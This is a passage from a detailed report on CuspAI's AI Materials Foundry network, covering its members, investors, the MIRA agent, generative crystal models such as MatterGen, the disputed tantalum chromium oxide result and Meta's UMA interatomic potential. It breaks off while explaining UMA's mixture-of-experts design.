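# CuspAI's AI Materials Foundry: its members, what each contributes and what they hope to make

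## What the AI Materials Foundry is and who belongs to it

The AI Materials Foundry (the Foundry) is a network of 49 companies, laboratories and data providers that plans to design new materials with artificial intelligence and then make and test them. CuspAI, a British company in Cambridge, launched it on 20 July 2026 and supplies the software that connects the members. The Foundry is not a foundry in the chip industry's sense of a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, though several of its members run or equip such factories.

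CuspAI argued in its launch announcement that finding materials with software takes good training data, a lot of computing power, laboratories that can make physical samples of the designs, and specialists who can interpret the results. North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries* reproduces the announcement in full. Nvidia, the chip designer, is to provide the computing. Meta's Fundamental AI Research team develops the Universal Model for Atoms (UMA), which simulates how atoms interact. Two crystal databases and the publisher Wiley supply data, and fifteen laboratories do the experiments. A member starts by stating what it needs, such as a polymer below a certain cost, and CuspAI's software agent, MIRA, proposes candidates and distributes the work across the network. CuspAI also plans a hub for each of three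 regions (Europe, Asia-Pacific and the US), according to IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026).

CuspAI confirmed on the same day that it had raised $450 million. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) described a plan for members to pool their data, laboratories and computing power. "Pool" is probably too strong, because CuspAI promised to protect each partner's data in a private copy of the platform. Competitors such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron probably could not have joined otherwise.

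### Why new materials take years to find

Chemists can describe far more materials than anyone could ever make. In *CuspAI*, an essay for the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, Coyne (2026) estimated that the traditional search for a material takes more than ten years of trial and error. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government investment fund, put it at "years or even decades". Kleiner Perkins and Sovereign AI have both invested in CuspAI, but such estimates are common.

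Choosing what to try is only part of the delay. Chemists also have to work out how to make each new compound, including which ingredients to use, in what order and at what temperature. Many compounds that look stable in calculations fall apart or turn out to be something else. A sample that does form still has to be purified, measured and tested under the conditions of its intended use, and a failure at any of these stages sends the chemist back to the start. If it passes, someone still has to work out how to make tonnes of it at a price buyers will pay.

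CuspAI's method is **inverse design**. Ordinarily a chemist picks a material and then measures or calculates its properties. In inverse design, the customer specifies the properties and the software looks for a structure that comes close to having them. No formula gives that structure directly, and many structures may fit, or none. So in practice the software proposes a great many structures, predicts the properties of each and keeps the best.

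The proposals come from a **generative model**, which learns from known structures and produces new ones, in this case molecules or crystals. One early type, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses each known structure into a short list of numbers and a decoder that learns to rebuild the structure from that list. Given a list that doesn't match any known structure, the decoder produces a new structure. Many newer models start from randomly placed atoms and shift them, step by step, towards an arrangement that resembles the training examples. Developers can steer either type by training it on structures labelled with their properties.

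Nothing in the design of a model like this steers it towards materials that a chemist can make. According to Fortune (2025), some chemists criticised earlier AI efforts for this, including Google DeepMind's GNoME, which in 2023 produced formulas for 380,000 supposedly stable materials. Researchers still evaluate most generative models only in computer simulations, according to the University of Cambridge, so many of the predicted materials never reach a laboratory. CuspAI aims to address this with what its chief executive, Edwards, calls "synthesis-aware" models. He told Kahn (2025), in *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million*, that these models are more likely to suggest things that chemical companies can produce.

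To sort good proposals from bad ones, the software needs the energy of each arrangement of atoms, which determines whether a crystal holds together and how strongly a pore binds a molecule of carbon dioxide. Quantum mechanics gives the exact answer in principle, but the equation for N electrons involves 3N coordinates at once, and the computing time needed to solve it exactly rises extremely fast as N grows. **Density functional theory** (DFT) instead uses the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates and is enough to determine the lowest possible energy. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in that energy, which covers the subtler ways electrons avoid one another, so every practical DFT calculation approximates it. DFT is accurate enough to be the field's standard, but it is slow. In the usual versions, computing time grows roughly with the cube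 of the number of electrons, so a structure twice as large takes about eight times as long. CuspAI speaks of search spaces of 300 trillion structures. At one hour each, DFT would need some 34 billion years of computer time.

A **machine-learned interatomic potential** is a model trained on DFT results for a large set of structures to predict a material's energy and the forces on its atoms. Most such models calculate the total energy as a sum of contributions, one per atom, each depending on that atom's surroundings. The force on an atom is then the rate at which the total energy falls as the atom moves. A program can use these forces to simulate the material's motion by moving every atom a tiny distance, recalculating the forces, and repeating. This can run thousands of times faster than DFT. However, the model reproduces DFT's errors, and it can fail badly on structures unlike any in its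 training set. Meta's UMA is a family of such potentials.

In a typical search, the generative model proposes materials, the fast potential rules out most of them, DFT rechecks some of the rest, and chemists try to make the few that remain. Computers speed up every step except the last. David Fairen-Jimenez, a professor of molecular engineering at Cambridge, expresses roughly this reservation in The Star's *British AI startup targets new materials*, a Bloomberg report. He has founded two materials companies and does not work with CuspAI. He called machine learning "super useful" but did not expect "some magic coming from machine learning alone".

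### CuspAI and its money

Chad Edwards and Max Welling founded CuspAI in 2024. Edwards is a chemist from South Wales who worked at BASF and Google Quantum AI, and later led the commercial side of Cambridge Quantum as it grew from 14 employees to more than 550. Northzone's *Material Revolution* (2026), a profile by one of CuspAI's investors, traces the idea for the company to Edwards's time at Cambridge Quantum, where firms from different industries all wanted materials nobody could supply. Welling, the chief technology officer, co-invented the variational autoencoder, was a vice president at Microsoft Research and is still a professor at the University of Amsterdam.

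CuspAI began with carbon capture. Edwards told Maddyness (2025) that pulling carbon dioxide out of the air would become much more realistic at scale if the cost fell below $150 a tonne, and that existing materials were too inefficient. With researchers from Meta, CuspAI built a library of 300 trillion possible metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules) and narrowed it to ten. It managed to make only some of them, and none beat what was already on the market. The Star quoted Edwards as saying they "weren't state of the art." CuspAI left this result out of the launch announcement, where it gave the same figure of 300 trillion structures for a different project, with the Finnish chemicals company Kemira.

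Over the following year the company focused more on chips, which Edwards attributed to demand from semiconductor suppliers "frantically searching for new materials". It also hired staff, and had about 30 employees in September 2025. Aron Walsh, a computational materials scientist, became chief scientific officer in January 2026 and kept a chair at Imperial College London, according to Kakar's *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI*. Markus Hoffmann, the chief strategy officer, used to run partnerships for Google's quantum computing group. John Giannandrea, who previously led AI at Google and then at Apple, is working part-time to set up the American operation.

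CuspAI lists among its advisers the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and Kristin Persson, a Berkeley professor who leads the Materials Project, a large effort to compute the properties of inorganic materials. The others are Martin van den Brink, former chief technology officer of the chip-equipment maker ASML; John Browne, former head of BP; Verity Harding, former head of policy at Google DeepMind; Giannandrea; and Abhi Talwalkar, a semiconductor executive who joined at the launch.

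CuspAI has disclosed three rounds of investment:

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Foundry members and state-backed funds among the investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2024 | $30 million | not disclosed | none identified |
| Series A | September 2025 | $100 million | $520 million | Nvidia (through NVentures), Samsung (through Samsung Ventures), Hyundai Motor Group; Singapore's Temasek |
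| Series B | July 2026 | $450 million | $2.6 billion | AMD (through AMD Ventures); the UK's Sovereign AI, the Netherlands' Invest-NL, Temasek |

Kleiner Perkins and New Enterprise Associates (NEA) led the latest round, with what CuspAI called "significant participation" from Bezos Expeditions, the Amazon founder's investment fund. CuspAI's valuation rose fivefold in ten months, during which it published no evidence of a material in commercial use. eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* (2026) similarly noted that the Kemira candidates have not yet been shown to be economical to manufacture or to work at industrial scale.

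The three rounds add up to $580 million. CuspAI gives its total as over $650 million, and Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* puts it at more than $670 million, which leaves $70 million to $90 million unaccounted for. Neither CuspAI nor the press has explained the difference. A small part may come from the Series A, which Quested (2025), in *CuspAI confirms $100m+ raise from global heavyweights as Hyundai joins throng*, described as "$100 million+". The rest could be an unannounced investment between rounds, grants or something else.

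### The members

The announcement has three lists: founding partners, a "lab network" and data partners. The table keeps those lists but sorts each by what the organisations mainly do, which is a matter of judgement for conglomerates such as Samsung and Merck.

| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial partners** | | **31** |
| AI, computing and IT services | AMD, LG CNS, Meta, Nvidia, SoftBank Corp. | 5 |
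| Chip manufacturers | Kioxia, Samsung, VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company | 3 |
| Chip-making equipment and scientific instruments | Applied Materials, ASMPT, Hitachi High-Tech, Lam Research, Shimadzu, Tokyo Electron | 6 |
| Materials for chips, displays and other electronics | Fujifilm, JSR Corporation, Merck, Qnity Electronics, Resonac, Universal Display Corporation | 6 |
| Chemicals, catalysts and general materials | 3M, Henkel, Johnson Matthey, Kemira, Mitsui Chemicals, Topsoe, Umicore | 7 |
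| Cars and tyres | Goodyear, Hyundai Motor Group | 2 |
| Solar cells | Caelux, Oxford PV | 2 |
| **Laboratories** | | **15** |
| Universities | University of Amsterdam, Cambridge University, Eindhoven University of Technology, Technical University of Denmark | 4 |
| Research institutes and programmes | A*STAR, AMOLF, Big Chemistry, Dutch Institute for Fundamental Energy Research, Henry Royce Institute, imec, Tyndall National Institute | 7 |
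| Companies with specialised laboratories | ATLANT 3D, Avantium, hte, VSParticle | 4 |
| **Data partners** | Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, ICSD and FIZ Karlsruhe, Wiley | **3** |

The first list of members shows CuspAI's turn towards chips. Counting the processor designers Nvidia and AMD but not Shimadzu, 16 of the 31 industrial partners are in chips or electronic materials. Kemira is the only obvious representative of water treatment, one of the company's two original subjects. ASML is absent, although *From Algorithms to Atoms, Part II*, an essay from NEA (Tretikov, Chopin and colleagues, 2026), names it among CuspAI's announced partners. Evidently, a company can work with CuspAI without belonging to the Foundry.

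Two members fit awkwardly with the rest. SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms company, said it was excited to help speed up discovery by bringing together AI, data and computing, but did not say what it would contribute. LG CNS, a Korean IT services company, will run CuspAI's platform for Korean manufacturers that lack their own AI specialists, according to Nam (2026), in *LG CNS joins global AI alliance for new materials discovery*.

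The published list of members has 49 entries, but reports give different figures. CuspAI's announcement said "over 45", and most news outlets repeated it. A few wrote of 45 "companies", although the members include universities and institutes. The Star reported "more than 48". Both phrases are consistent with 49. A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, wrote that it was joining 47 other partners, which makes 48, and LG CNS also gave a total of 48. That is one fewer than the list, perhaps because a member signed late or someone counted two entries as one. CuspAI has not explained the difference.

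### Members who are also shareholders

At least four industrial partners have invested in CuspAI, directly or through a venture arm: Nvidia, Samsung, Hyundai and AMD. Mishcon de Reya (2025), CuspAI's lawyers for the Series A, confirmed the first three, and Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round* listed AMD Ventures among the new investors in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026) does not list Nvidia, Samsung or Hyundai among the Series B participants, so they may not have taken part, though CuspAI still counts all three as investors. The size of each holding is not public.

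Three governments also invested: Britain through Sovereign AI, the Netherlands through Invest-NL and Singapore through Temasek, which co-led the Series A. All three countries have publicly funded laboratories in the network. Seven of the fifteen laboratories are Dutch, including those run by companies. Britain's investment is probably modest. Tech.eu put Sovereign AI's usual investment at £5 million to £10 million, which would be at most 3% of a round of about £330 million.

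Some of the people involved with CuspAI also have ties to Foundry members. Talwalkar, who advises CuspAI, sits on the board of AMD, a member and investor, and chairs Lam Research, another member. LeCun was Meta's chief scientist when Kahn listed him among the advisers in September 2025. Welling's university is one of the Foundry's laboratories. Another is the Henry Royce Institute, of which Walsh's employer, Imperial, is a founding partner. Walsh also has a research project with the Cambridge scientist whose team is contributing to the Foundry.

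This is not unusual for a young company in a specialised field, and it does not make the members' statements false. Investors have often examined a company more closely than an outsider could, and Nvidia or Samsung would gain little from an ineffective materials supplier. But shareholders benefit when CuspAI looks successful, and CuspAI chose which statements to publish, so praise from Hyundai or Nvidia is weaker evidence than the same praise from a customer that owns no shares.

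CuspAI's website has 22 statements from members, which contain little that anyone could check. Nearly all are about what members hope or expect will happen. None of the 22 is from Samsung or AMD, both investors. Hyundai's executive mentions existing work with CuspAI but no outcome. Only Kemira describes a result. It says CuspAI screened "vast molecular spaces" and delivered viable candidates in a fraction of the time. Kemira has no disclosed shareholding in CuspAI, so its praise deserves more weight than the rest, though it too chose to be a partner and has its own reasons to want the project to look good.

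### What membership involves

CuspAI has not published what members pay, or whether all of them pay. It also has not disclosed any minimum contribution of money, data or laboratory time, how long membership lasts, how a member leaves, or who, if anyone, governs the network. Tretikov and colleagues write only that partners can take part "in a range of ways", from commissioning a material to learning how to use CuspAI's software in their own research departments. One founding member could therefore be running a large project while another attends occasional briefings, and the list of members would not show the difference.

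Members have mostly been just as vague about their own part. The Henry Royce Institute (2026) promised expertise, facilities and networks but gave no quantities. Geetika Gupta of Nvidia expected Nvidia to work mainly in "three-way collaborations" with CuspAI and one other partner, because firms in this business treat so much of what they know as "secret sauce". That suggests separate projects, each centred on CuspAI, rather than 49 organisations working together. A*STAR made the clearest commitment, signing a five-year agreement with CuspAI and saying that a first discovery project had begun. However, the five years apply to the research partnership and not necessarily to membership of the Foundry.

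It is also unclear who owns the results. In March 2025, according to Fortune, CuspAI's business model was to keep part of the intellectual property in each material and earn royalties on sales. LG CNS now tells Korean customers that they will own the patents on their new materials (Shin, 2026, *LG Corp. Joins Global AI New Materials Alliance as a Founding Member*). CuspAI may have changed its model, or it may offer different terms to different customers.

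The public terms also leave unclear how CuspAI will use members' data. LG CNS says that nobody will use its customers' data to train AI models. Yet CuspAI said in the launch announcement that every validated experimental result returned through Foundry programmes would add to its dataset, and that its advantage in data would widen with each completed programme. Both statements can be true if some members agree to share results and others refuse, or if CuspAI learns only from its own experiments. The difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to join.

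The membership seems to have been stable. No report of a new member or a departure had appeared by early December 2026, although CuspAI's website has a form for organisations that want to join. LG CNS was on the original list but announced its part a week after the launch.

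## MIRA: how a member's request passes through the network

CuspAI has not published the design of MIRA, the software agent that runs the Foundry's projects. The company's staff have released kUPS, the underlying simulation code, and some publish research on related problems, but apparently nothing on the agent itself. The fullest public description is one paragraph in the launch announcement. Published systems that do similar work give some idea of what that paragraph leaves out.

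### Specifying the material

CuspAI's announcement, which North American Clean Energy reproduced, gives a semiconductor with a target band gap as one example of a request. Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies, which form bands. The **band gap** is the energy an electron needs to jump from the highest filled band to the next one up, where it can move freely and carry a current. Metals have no gap and always conduct. In an insulator, the gap is so wide that hardly any electrons cross it. Semiconductors are in between, and silicon's gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV). Makers of power electronics often want a gap nearer 3 eV, because chips with a wider gap withstand higher voltages and temperatures.

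Suppose a chip company asks for a material with a band gap of 3.0 eV. Many known crystals come close, but most of them are useless in a chip, so the company would probably also rule out certain elements, set a maximum temperature for depositing the material, and require it to survive contact with air and with neighbouring materials on the chip. Kemira's water-treatment project is a real example of such a request. According to CuspAI (2026), the materials had to work at concentrations below one part per billion, be stable in water, be environmentally compatible and cost-effective, and be something a chemist could make.

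Software can't check some of these requirements by direct calculation. For example, nobody knows what a crystal will cost to manufacture until someone has made it, so a designer has to use a stand-in, such as the price of its elements. CuspAI has not said how MIRA turns these requirements into numbers or what it does when they conflict.

### Generating candidates

Meeting a member's request costs least when a suitable material already exists. Coyne wrote that CuspAI's agents search a proprietary database and also generate new candidates. CuspAI has disclosed almost nothing about how it generates them, except that it uses generative models trained on experimental data.

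MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft Research, has to stand in for MIRA here. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues described it in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Nature, 2025) and released the code. They thanked Welling, a former colleague, in the acknowledgements, but that isn't evidence that CuspAI uses the same method. MatterGen covers only inorganic crystals, so it suits the semiconductor example but couldn't have designed a polymer or a metal-organic framework.

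MatterGen is a **diffusion model**, which learns to undo damage. It represents a crystal by its unit cell, the small box of atoms that repeats in every direction. The description has three parts: the element of each atom, its position, and the size and shape of the box. During training, the software takes a known crystal and corrupts all three in many small steps:

- The atoms drift until their positions are completely random. An atom that leaves through one face of the box comes back in through the opposite face, because the next box is identical.
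- The box drifts towards a cube with about the average density of the training crystals.
- The elements disappear one by one behind a blank label.

A neural network is trained on crystals at every stage of this damage and learns which small change would bring each one closer to the original. To generate a new crystal, the software starts from the fully damaged state, with blank atoms scattered at random in a roughly cubic box, and applies the network's corrections repeatedly until a crystal forms. Rotating the damaged crystal rotates the corrections with it, so the network doesn't have to learn the same crystal again in every orientation. Welling helped invent networks with this property.

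Zeni and colleagues trained the base model on 607,683 structures with up to 20 atoms in the cell. It produces plausible crystals but ignores band gaps. To steer it, they added small adjustable modules, called adapters, to each layer of the network and trained it further on 42,000 structures whose band gaps they knew from DFT. At each step, the steered model calculates two corrections, one that ignores the target (*s*₀) and one that takes it into account (*s*₁), and then applies

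*s* = *s*₀ + *g*(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

where *g* sets the strength of the steering. At *g* = 0 the target has no effect. Above 1, the model exaggerates whatever distinguishes a 3.0 eV crystal from an ordinary one, which usually brings the results closer to the target but makes them less varied.

Zeni and colleagues did try a target of 3.0 eV, and the band gaps of the generated crystals shifted strongly towards it. However, the preprint *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) specified that this was a calculated band gap. The common forms of DFT underestimate band gaps, silicon's by nearly half. A crystal with a calculated gap of 3.0 eV could easily have a real gap of 4 eV or more, and the chip company would have to start again. CuspAI could correct for this with more demanding calculations, or with measured band gaps if it has enough of them.

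Calculations suggest that most of the crystals are stable or nearly stable. A crystal is stable if no combination of other materials made from the same elements has a lower energy. Of 1,024 unsteered structures that Zeni and colleagues checked with DFT, 75% came within 0.1 eV per atom of the lowest-energy combination, but only 3% went below it. The rest might still form, since many useful materials are slightly unstable, but this is less certain.

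Training data affects what a generative model produces. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) reports that oxides made up 21.2% of MatterGen's output when it was trained on a small dataset and 10.9% when it was trained on a larger one. This supports CuspAI's argument that its data gives it an advantage, though it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

### The material that MatterGen's designers made

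Zeni and colleagues made one of their designs in the laboratory. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values of bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. Steel's is about 160 gigapascals (GPa). They filtered the 32,768 candidates for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen, which left 75. Experts picked four, and the team managed to make one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium with the intended formula TaCr₂O₆.

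The target for this material was 200 GPa. The team pressed a tiny tip into the sample to measure a related kind of stiffness, Young's modulus, and converted the result. Four measurements gave an average of 158 GPa and a maximum of 169. The paper's claim that the result is within 20% of the target depends on using the maximum, since the average is 21% below. Zeni and colleagues justified this by saying that the powder sample probably contained gaps, which would make it seem softer than it is. That's reasonable, but the conversion also relied on a calculated value of 0.30 for Poisson's ratio. With a value of 0.25, the maximum would have been 135 GPa.

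Crystals that other chemists had already made provide better evidence that the steering works. Among the 32,768 candidates, the team found 101 that matched experimentally verified structures missing from the training data. It calculated, rather than measured, the bulk modulus of 95 of them. The values differed from their targets by an average of 23 GPa.

The material was probably not new. MatterGen assigns one element to each position in a crystal, but in the sample, tantalum and chromium atoms shared positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. Zeni and colleagues reported this and presented the sample as a disordered version of their design. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their X-ray data and identified the sample as a type of oxide that chemists first reported in 1971, with tantalum and chromium in equal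 parts.

MatterGen's design was about 33% tantalum and 67% chromium. Juelsholt got 43% tantalum and 57% chromium from the same data, which is closer to the old compound than to the design. Juelsholt blamed the difference on an error in the original analysis, which had in effect assumed that the atoms don't vibrate. Juelsholt's figure is also uncertain, because the fit needed a correction for an instrument that the Nature paper doesn't describe.

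Juelsholt overstates the case in places. The abstract describes the new and old compounds as identical, although nobody had reported that exact composition before. The title says that MatterGen predicts compounds from its training data, but by Juelsholt's own account the 1971 compound was in the reference data the team used to check for novelty, while the training data contained ordered versions of it. This doesn't clear MatterGen, because the novelty check missed a compound that was on the list. Microsoft's *MatterGen* describes a matching algorithm designed to catch disordered duplicates. It may have failed here because Zeni and colleagues counted structures with different proportions of the same elements as distinct, even if they could belong to one continuous series of alloys.

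I'd put more weight on another of Juelsholt's points.

The 1971 compound has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, so it would have suited a customer who wanted 200 GPa better than the new material.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, a 2026 review, treats the case as a sign that disorder remains difficult for generative models. Some newer models can handle it. *Dis-GEN* (Petersen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at institutions including the Technical University of Denmark and A*STAR, both Foundry laboratories. Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, co-wrote one of the papers on disorder that Juelsholt cites, so the company presumably knows the problem well, but it has not said how MIRA deals with it.

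Novelty can be hard to judge even without disorder. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) examined MatterGen crystals that matched nothing in the training data. One was a training structure with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training structures stacked together.

### Predicting properties and choosing a shortlist

MIRA next has to predict how each candidate would behave. CuspAI says it can do this for millions. Interatomic potentials such as Meta's UMA can test whether a crystal is stable but don't predict its band gap. For that, MIRA would need DFT or a separate model trained on known band gaps. CuspAI has not said which it uses.

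Rosa Del Mar (2026), a machine-written interview summary that calls for some caution, reports that Welling described a sequence of filters, running from calculations that need little computing power to ones that need a lot. He also said that CuspAI's staff first assemble each workflow by hand, then automate it piece by piece, and that he expects human experts to stay involved for a long time. MOFGen, a published system for designing metal-organic frameworks, divides the work in a similar way. *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2025) describes a language model that proposes compositions, a diffusion model that generates the structures, and further agents that filter them by quantum calculation and judge whether a chemist could make them.

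Even a very accurate filter can produce a bad shortlist when good materials are rare. The numbers in this table are invented. Out of a million candidates, 100 would work. Each filter keeps 90% of the good candidates, and the first one passes 1% of the bad ones.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Good candidates | Bad candidates | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
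| After the first filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After a second filter that makes unrelated errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| After a second filter that repeats half of the first one's errors | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The first filter classifies about 99% of candidates correctly, but more than 99% of those it passes are bad. If a fraction *p* of candidates are good, and the filter passes a fraction *s* of the good ones and *f* of the bad ones, the good share of the shortlist is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* must be even smaller for most of the shortlist to be good.

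The last two rows differ only in whether the filters make the same mistakes. A laboratory that made 20 materials chosen at random from the third row's shortlist could expect about nine successes, but it would most likely get none from the fourth row's. Filters that share training data may well share mistakes. If a fast model trained on DFT results is followed by DFT itself, the two filters will let through many of the materials that DFT gets wrong. Experiments are valuable partly because their errors have different causes.

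Small errors matter for some properties, such as stability. Stability depends on small differences between large energies, so a small error can make an unstable crystal look stable, or the reverse. A model can therefore predict a crystal's energy of formation well and still be bad at telling which crystals are stable. This is partly why Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for models that act as filters, in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*. Persson, one of CuspAI's advisers, is a co-author.

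Edwards told Maddyness in March 2025 that CuspAI's platform had a "projected 90% success rate", compared with about 6% for existing methods. He didn't define success. In the invented example, a shortlist with 90% good candidates would require the filters together to let through only about one bad candidate in 100,000. CuspAI has published nothing to support such a figure, and its disappointing carbon-capture project is evidence against it.

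Published experiments have had mixed results even with the easier task of making crystals predicted to be stable, without also aiming for a particular band gap. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes attempts to make 16 compounds, chosen in an effort to find ones a chemist could make. Seven succeeded, and two others produced the right composition with a different arrangement of atoms. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database already held the same or a similar structure for six of those nine. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports another team's attempts to make 34 predicted compounds from large databases. Only three formed ordered, stable structures that nobody had reported before.

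### Making and testing the shortlist

MIRA designs a synthesis route for each chosen candidate to suit the equipment in the network's laboratories. A powder laboratory might heat a mixture of oxides in a furnace, while a chip laboratory would more likely deposit a thin film. The choice matters for the semiconductor request because tests on a powder can confirm the band gap but not whether the material would work as a film on a wafer.

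MIRA then assigns the work by "capability, geography and throughput", in CuspAI's words. Capability matters because a laboratory needs the right equipment, such as a suitable furnace. SiliconANGLE's *AI materials science startup CuspAI raises $450M in funding* (2026) interprets throughput as production capacity. Geography could mean shipping times, export rules or a customer's wish to keep the work in one country. CuspAI has not explained how MIRA weighs the three, whether a laboratory can turn down a job, or who approves the choice.

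One risk is testing whatever is easiest to make. The team that attempted 34 compounds chose only ones suitable for arc melting, which is cheap and fast. That was sensible for their purpose, but an agent that puts too much weight on throughput could pass over a better semiconductor because it takes a month to grow.

The last step in the announcement is returning results to the model. A success is fairly simple to use, provided the laboratory has identified the material correctly. If Microsoft's team had fed its sample back into MatterGen as TaCr₂O₆, and Juelsholt's analysis is right, the model would have learned from a wrong composition. Failures are harder to use because, when no crystal forms, the prediction may have been wrong or the furnace may have been 100 degrees too cool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, call this a credit assignment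 problem: the system has to work out which of its parts to correct. They propose sending feedback from experiments to the agent, to the models it uses and even to the choice of training data. CuspAI has said only that MIRA "feeds results back into the model".

Edwards told Kahn in September 2025 that CuspAI had taken less than six months to go from a customer's request to a new material that met the specification, and that the time might fall to one or two months within two years. He didn't name the material. On its web page *Join the materials discovery revolution*, CuspAI adds a stage after synthesis, "scale", which means getting to a product ready for manufacture. It has given no timetable for that stage.

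### Whether results stay private

Suppose a laboratory confirms that one of the candidates has a gap of 3.0 eV. The company that paid for the search will want to keep this result from its competitors, several of which may also be in the Foundry. CuspAI has promised members private copies of the platform ("private instances"), but it has also promised that its own dataset will grow with every validated result.

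If the successful crystal goes into the training data of a shared model, MIRA becomes more likely to propose similar crystals to the next customer with a similar request, so a competitor could benefit without seeing the result. Members evidently care about their advantage over competitors. Mitsui Chemicals, in its statement on CuspAI's website, called the Foundry an opportunity to "structurally strengthen our competitive advantage".

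At least three arrangements could reconcile the two promises, though they involve different sacrifices.

A member could agree by contract to let CuspAI keep certain results, perhaps after a delay so that the member can file a patent first. Or the member could share only its failures. Chemists rarely publish failed experiments, and a filter needs records of bad candidates that looked good in order to improve. Failures still reveal what a company is looking for, but it would probably share them more readily than its successes.

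With federated learning, each private instance could train its own copy of the model and send CuspAI only the changes to the model's internal numbers, not the data. CuspAI would average the changes from many members and send the improved model back. This isn't perfectly private, because the changes can reveal something about a member's data, especially when the member has only a few dozen results. CuspAI could add random noise to hide individual results, but this would make the model somewhat less accurate.

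**Separate models.** CuspAI could give each member its own model, or a shared base model with a private add-on. The add-on could work roughly like MatterGen's adapters, if the base model stayed fixed and only the add-on learned from the member's data. The member's data would not leak, but CuspAI would learn nothing from that member's experiments.

CuspAI has not described any of these arrangements. Private instances of the platform come closest to the third, but they could still send results to a shared model, and CuspAI has not said whether the models are separate. The second does not fit well with CuspAI's claim about its dataset, because sharing updates improves a model without adding data. Consent negotiated in each contract seems most likely and would fit what LG CNS has promised its customers, although "every" validated result would then be an exaggeration.

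### Who owns a discovery

Ownership could follow one of three familiar arrangements. The customer could pay a fee and own the material outright. CuspAI could own it and sell the customer a licence, perhaps limited to one use, so that a chip company gets the rights for chips and CuspAI can offer the same material to a maker of solar cells. Or they could share the rights, with CuspAI taking a royalty. CuspAI described something like this shared arrangement in 2025, and LG CNS has since promised its customers outright ownership. Neither the launch announcement nor CuspAI's website sets out any terms.

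CuspAI also develops materials for itself, though Edwards told Kahn that it had so far put more emphasis on commissioned work. This could become awkward if CuspAI wants a material for its own use that resembles one a customer has requested. CuspAI has also not said who may use the remaining designs from the Kemira project, which produced more than 5,000 and took about 20 forward.

British and American courts have ruled that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent, so someone has to identify a person who contributed enough to count as one. That might be the chemist who wrote the specification, a CuspAI scientist who chose the candidate, or someone at the laboratory who found a way to make it. The material also has to be new, so a company that tried to patent the tantalum chromium oxide would have to explain how it differed from the one reported in 1971, although the company might still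 be able to patent a new use. CuspAI has not said whether the laboratories that make its candidates receive any share of the rights.

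## Meta: a model that predicts the forces between atoms

According to SiliconANGLE, MIRA relies partly on UMA, a model that Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) released in 2025. CuspAI's toolkit, kUPS, can run simulations using the forces that a model like UMA predicts.

SiliconANGLE also wrote, incorrectly, that UMA maps the electronic properties of compounds. UMA predicts energies and forces, not electronic properties such as band gaps, although it was trained on DFT calculations, which do model electrons.

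### What UMA calculates

The user gives UMA the element and position of every atom and, for a crystal, the dimensions of the repeating box. For a molecule, the user can also set the total electric charge and the spin, which depends on how many electrons are unpaired. UMA returns the energy, the forces and, for crystals, the stress, which shows how strongly the box tends to expand or shrink.

The user also has to choose a task. Meta's FAIR Chemistry documentation lists five: catalysts, inorganic materials, molecules and polymers, molecular crystals, and metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) for capturing carbon dioxide from air. Each task corresponds to a dataset with its own version of DFT, and these versions give different energies for identical atoms, so users can't safely compare energies from two tasks. This is awkward for a project that involves both a molecule and the solid it turns into.

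UMA's small and medium versions calculate the force on atom *i* from the energy *E*:

**F**ᵢ = −∂*E*/∂**r**ᵢ

Here **r**ᵢ is the atom's position, and the minus sign means the force points towards lower energy. A neural network could predict forces directly, which is quicker, but those forces might not match any energy function. An atom could then return to its starting point with extra energy, and over a million steps the simulated material might heat up without a physical cause.

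In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained their largest version, UMA-L, with the quicker method. On one test set of inorganic crystals, UMA-L had a lower average force error than the medium version, UMA-M. But its error in predicting a crystal's highest vibration frequency was more than five times as large as UMA-M's. Vibrations depend on how the force changes when an atom moves very slightly, so a low average force error is weak evidence that a model will simulate a material well.

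### How a large model stays fast

A single model for five areas of chemistry needs many parameters, but a simulation may have to run the model millions of times. Meta's solution is a **mixture of linear experts**. Where an ordinary network would multiply its input *x* by one matrix of weights, UMA has several matrices, *W*₁ to *W*ₖ, called experts. It combines them in proportions *α*₁ to *α*ₖ:

*y* = *α*₁*W*₁*x* + … + *α*ₖ*W*ₖ*x* = (*α*₁*W*₁ + … + *α*ₖ*W*ₖ)*x*

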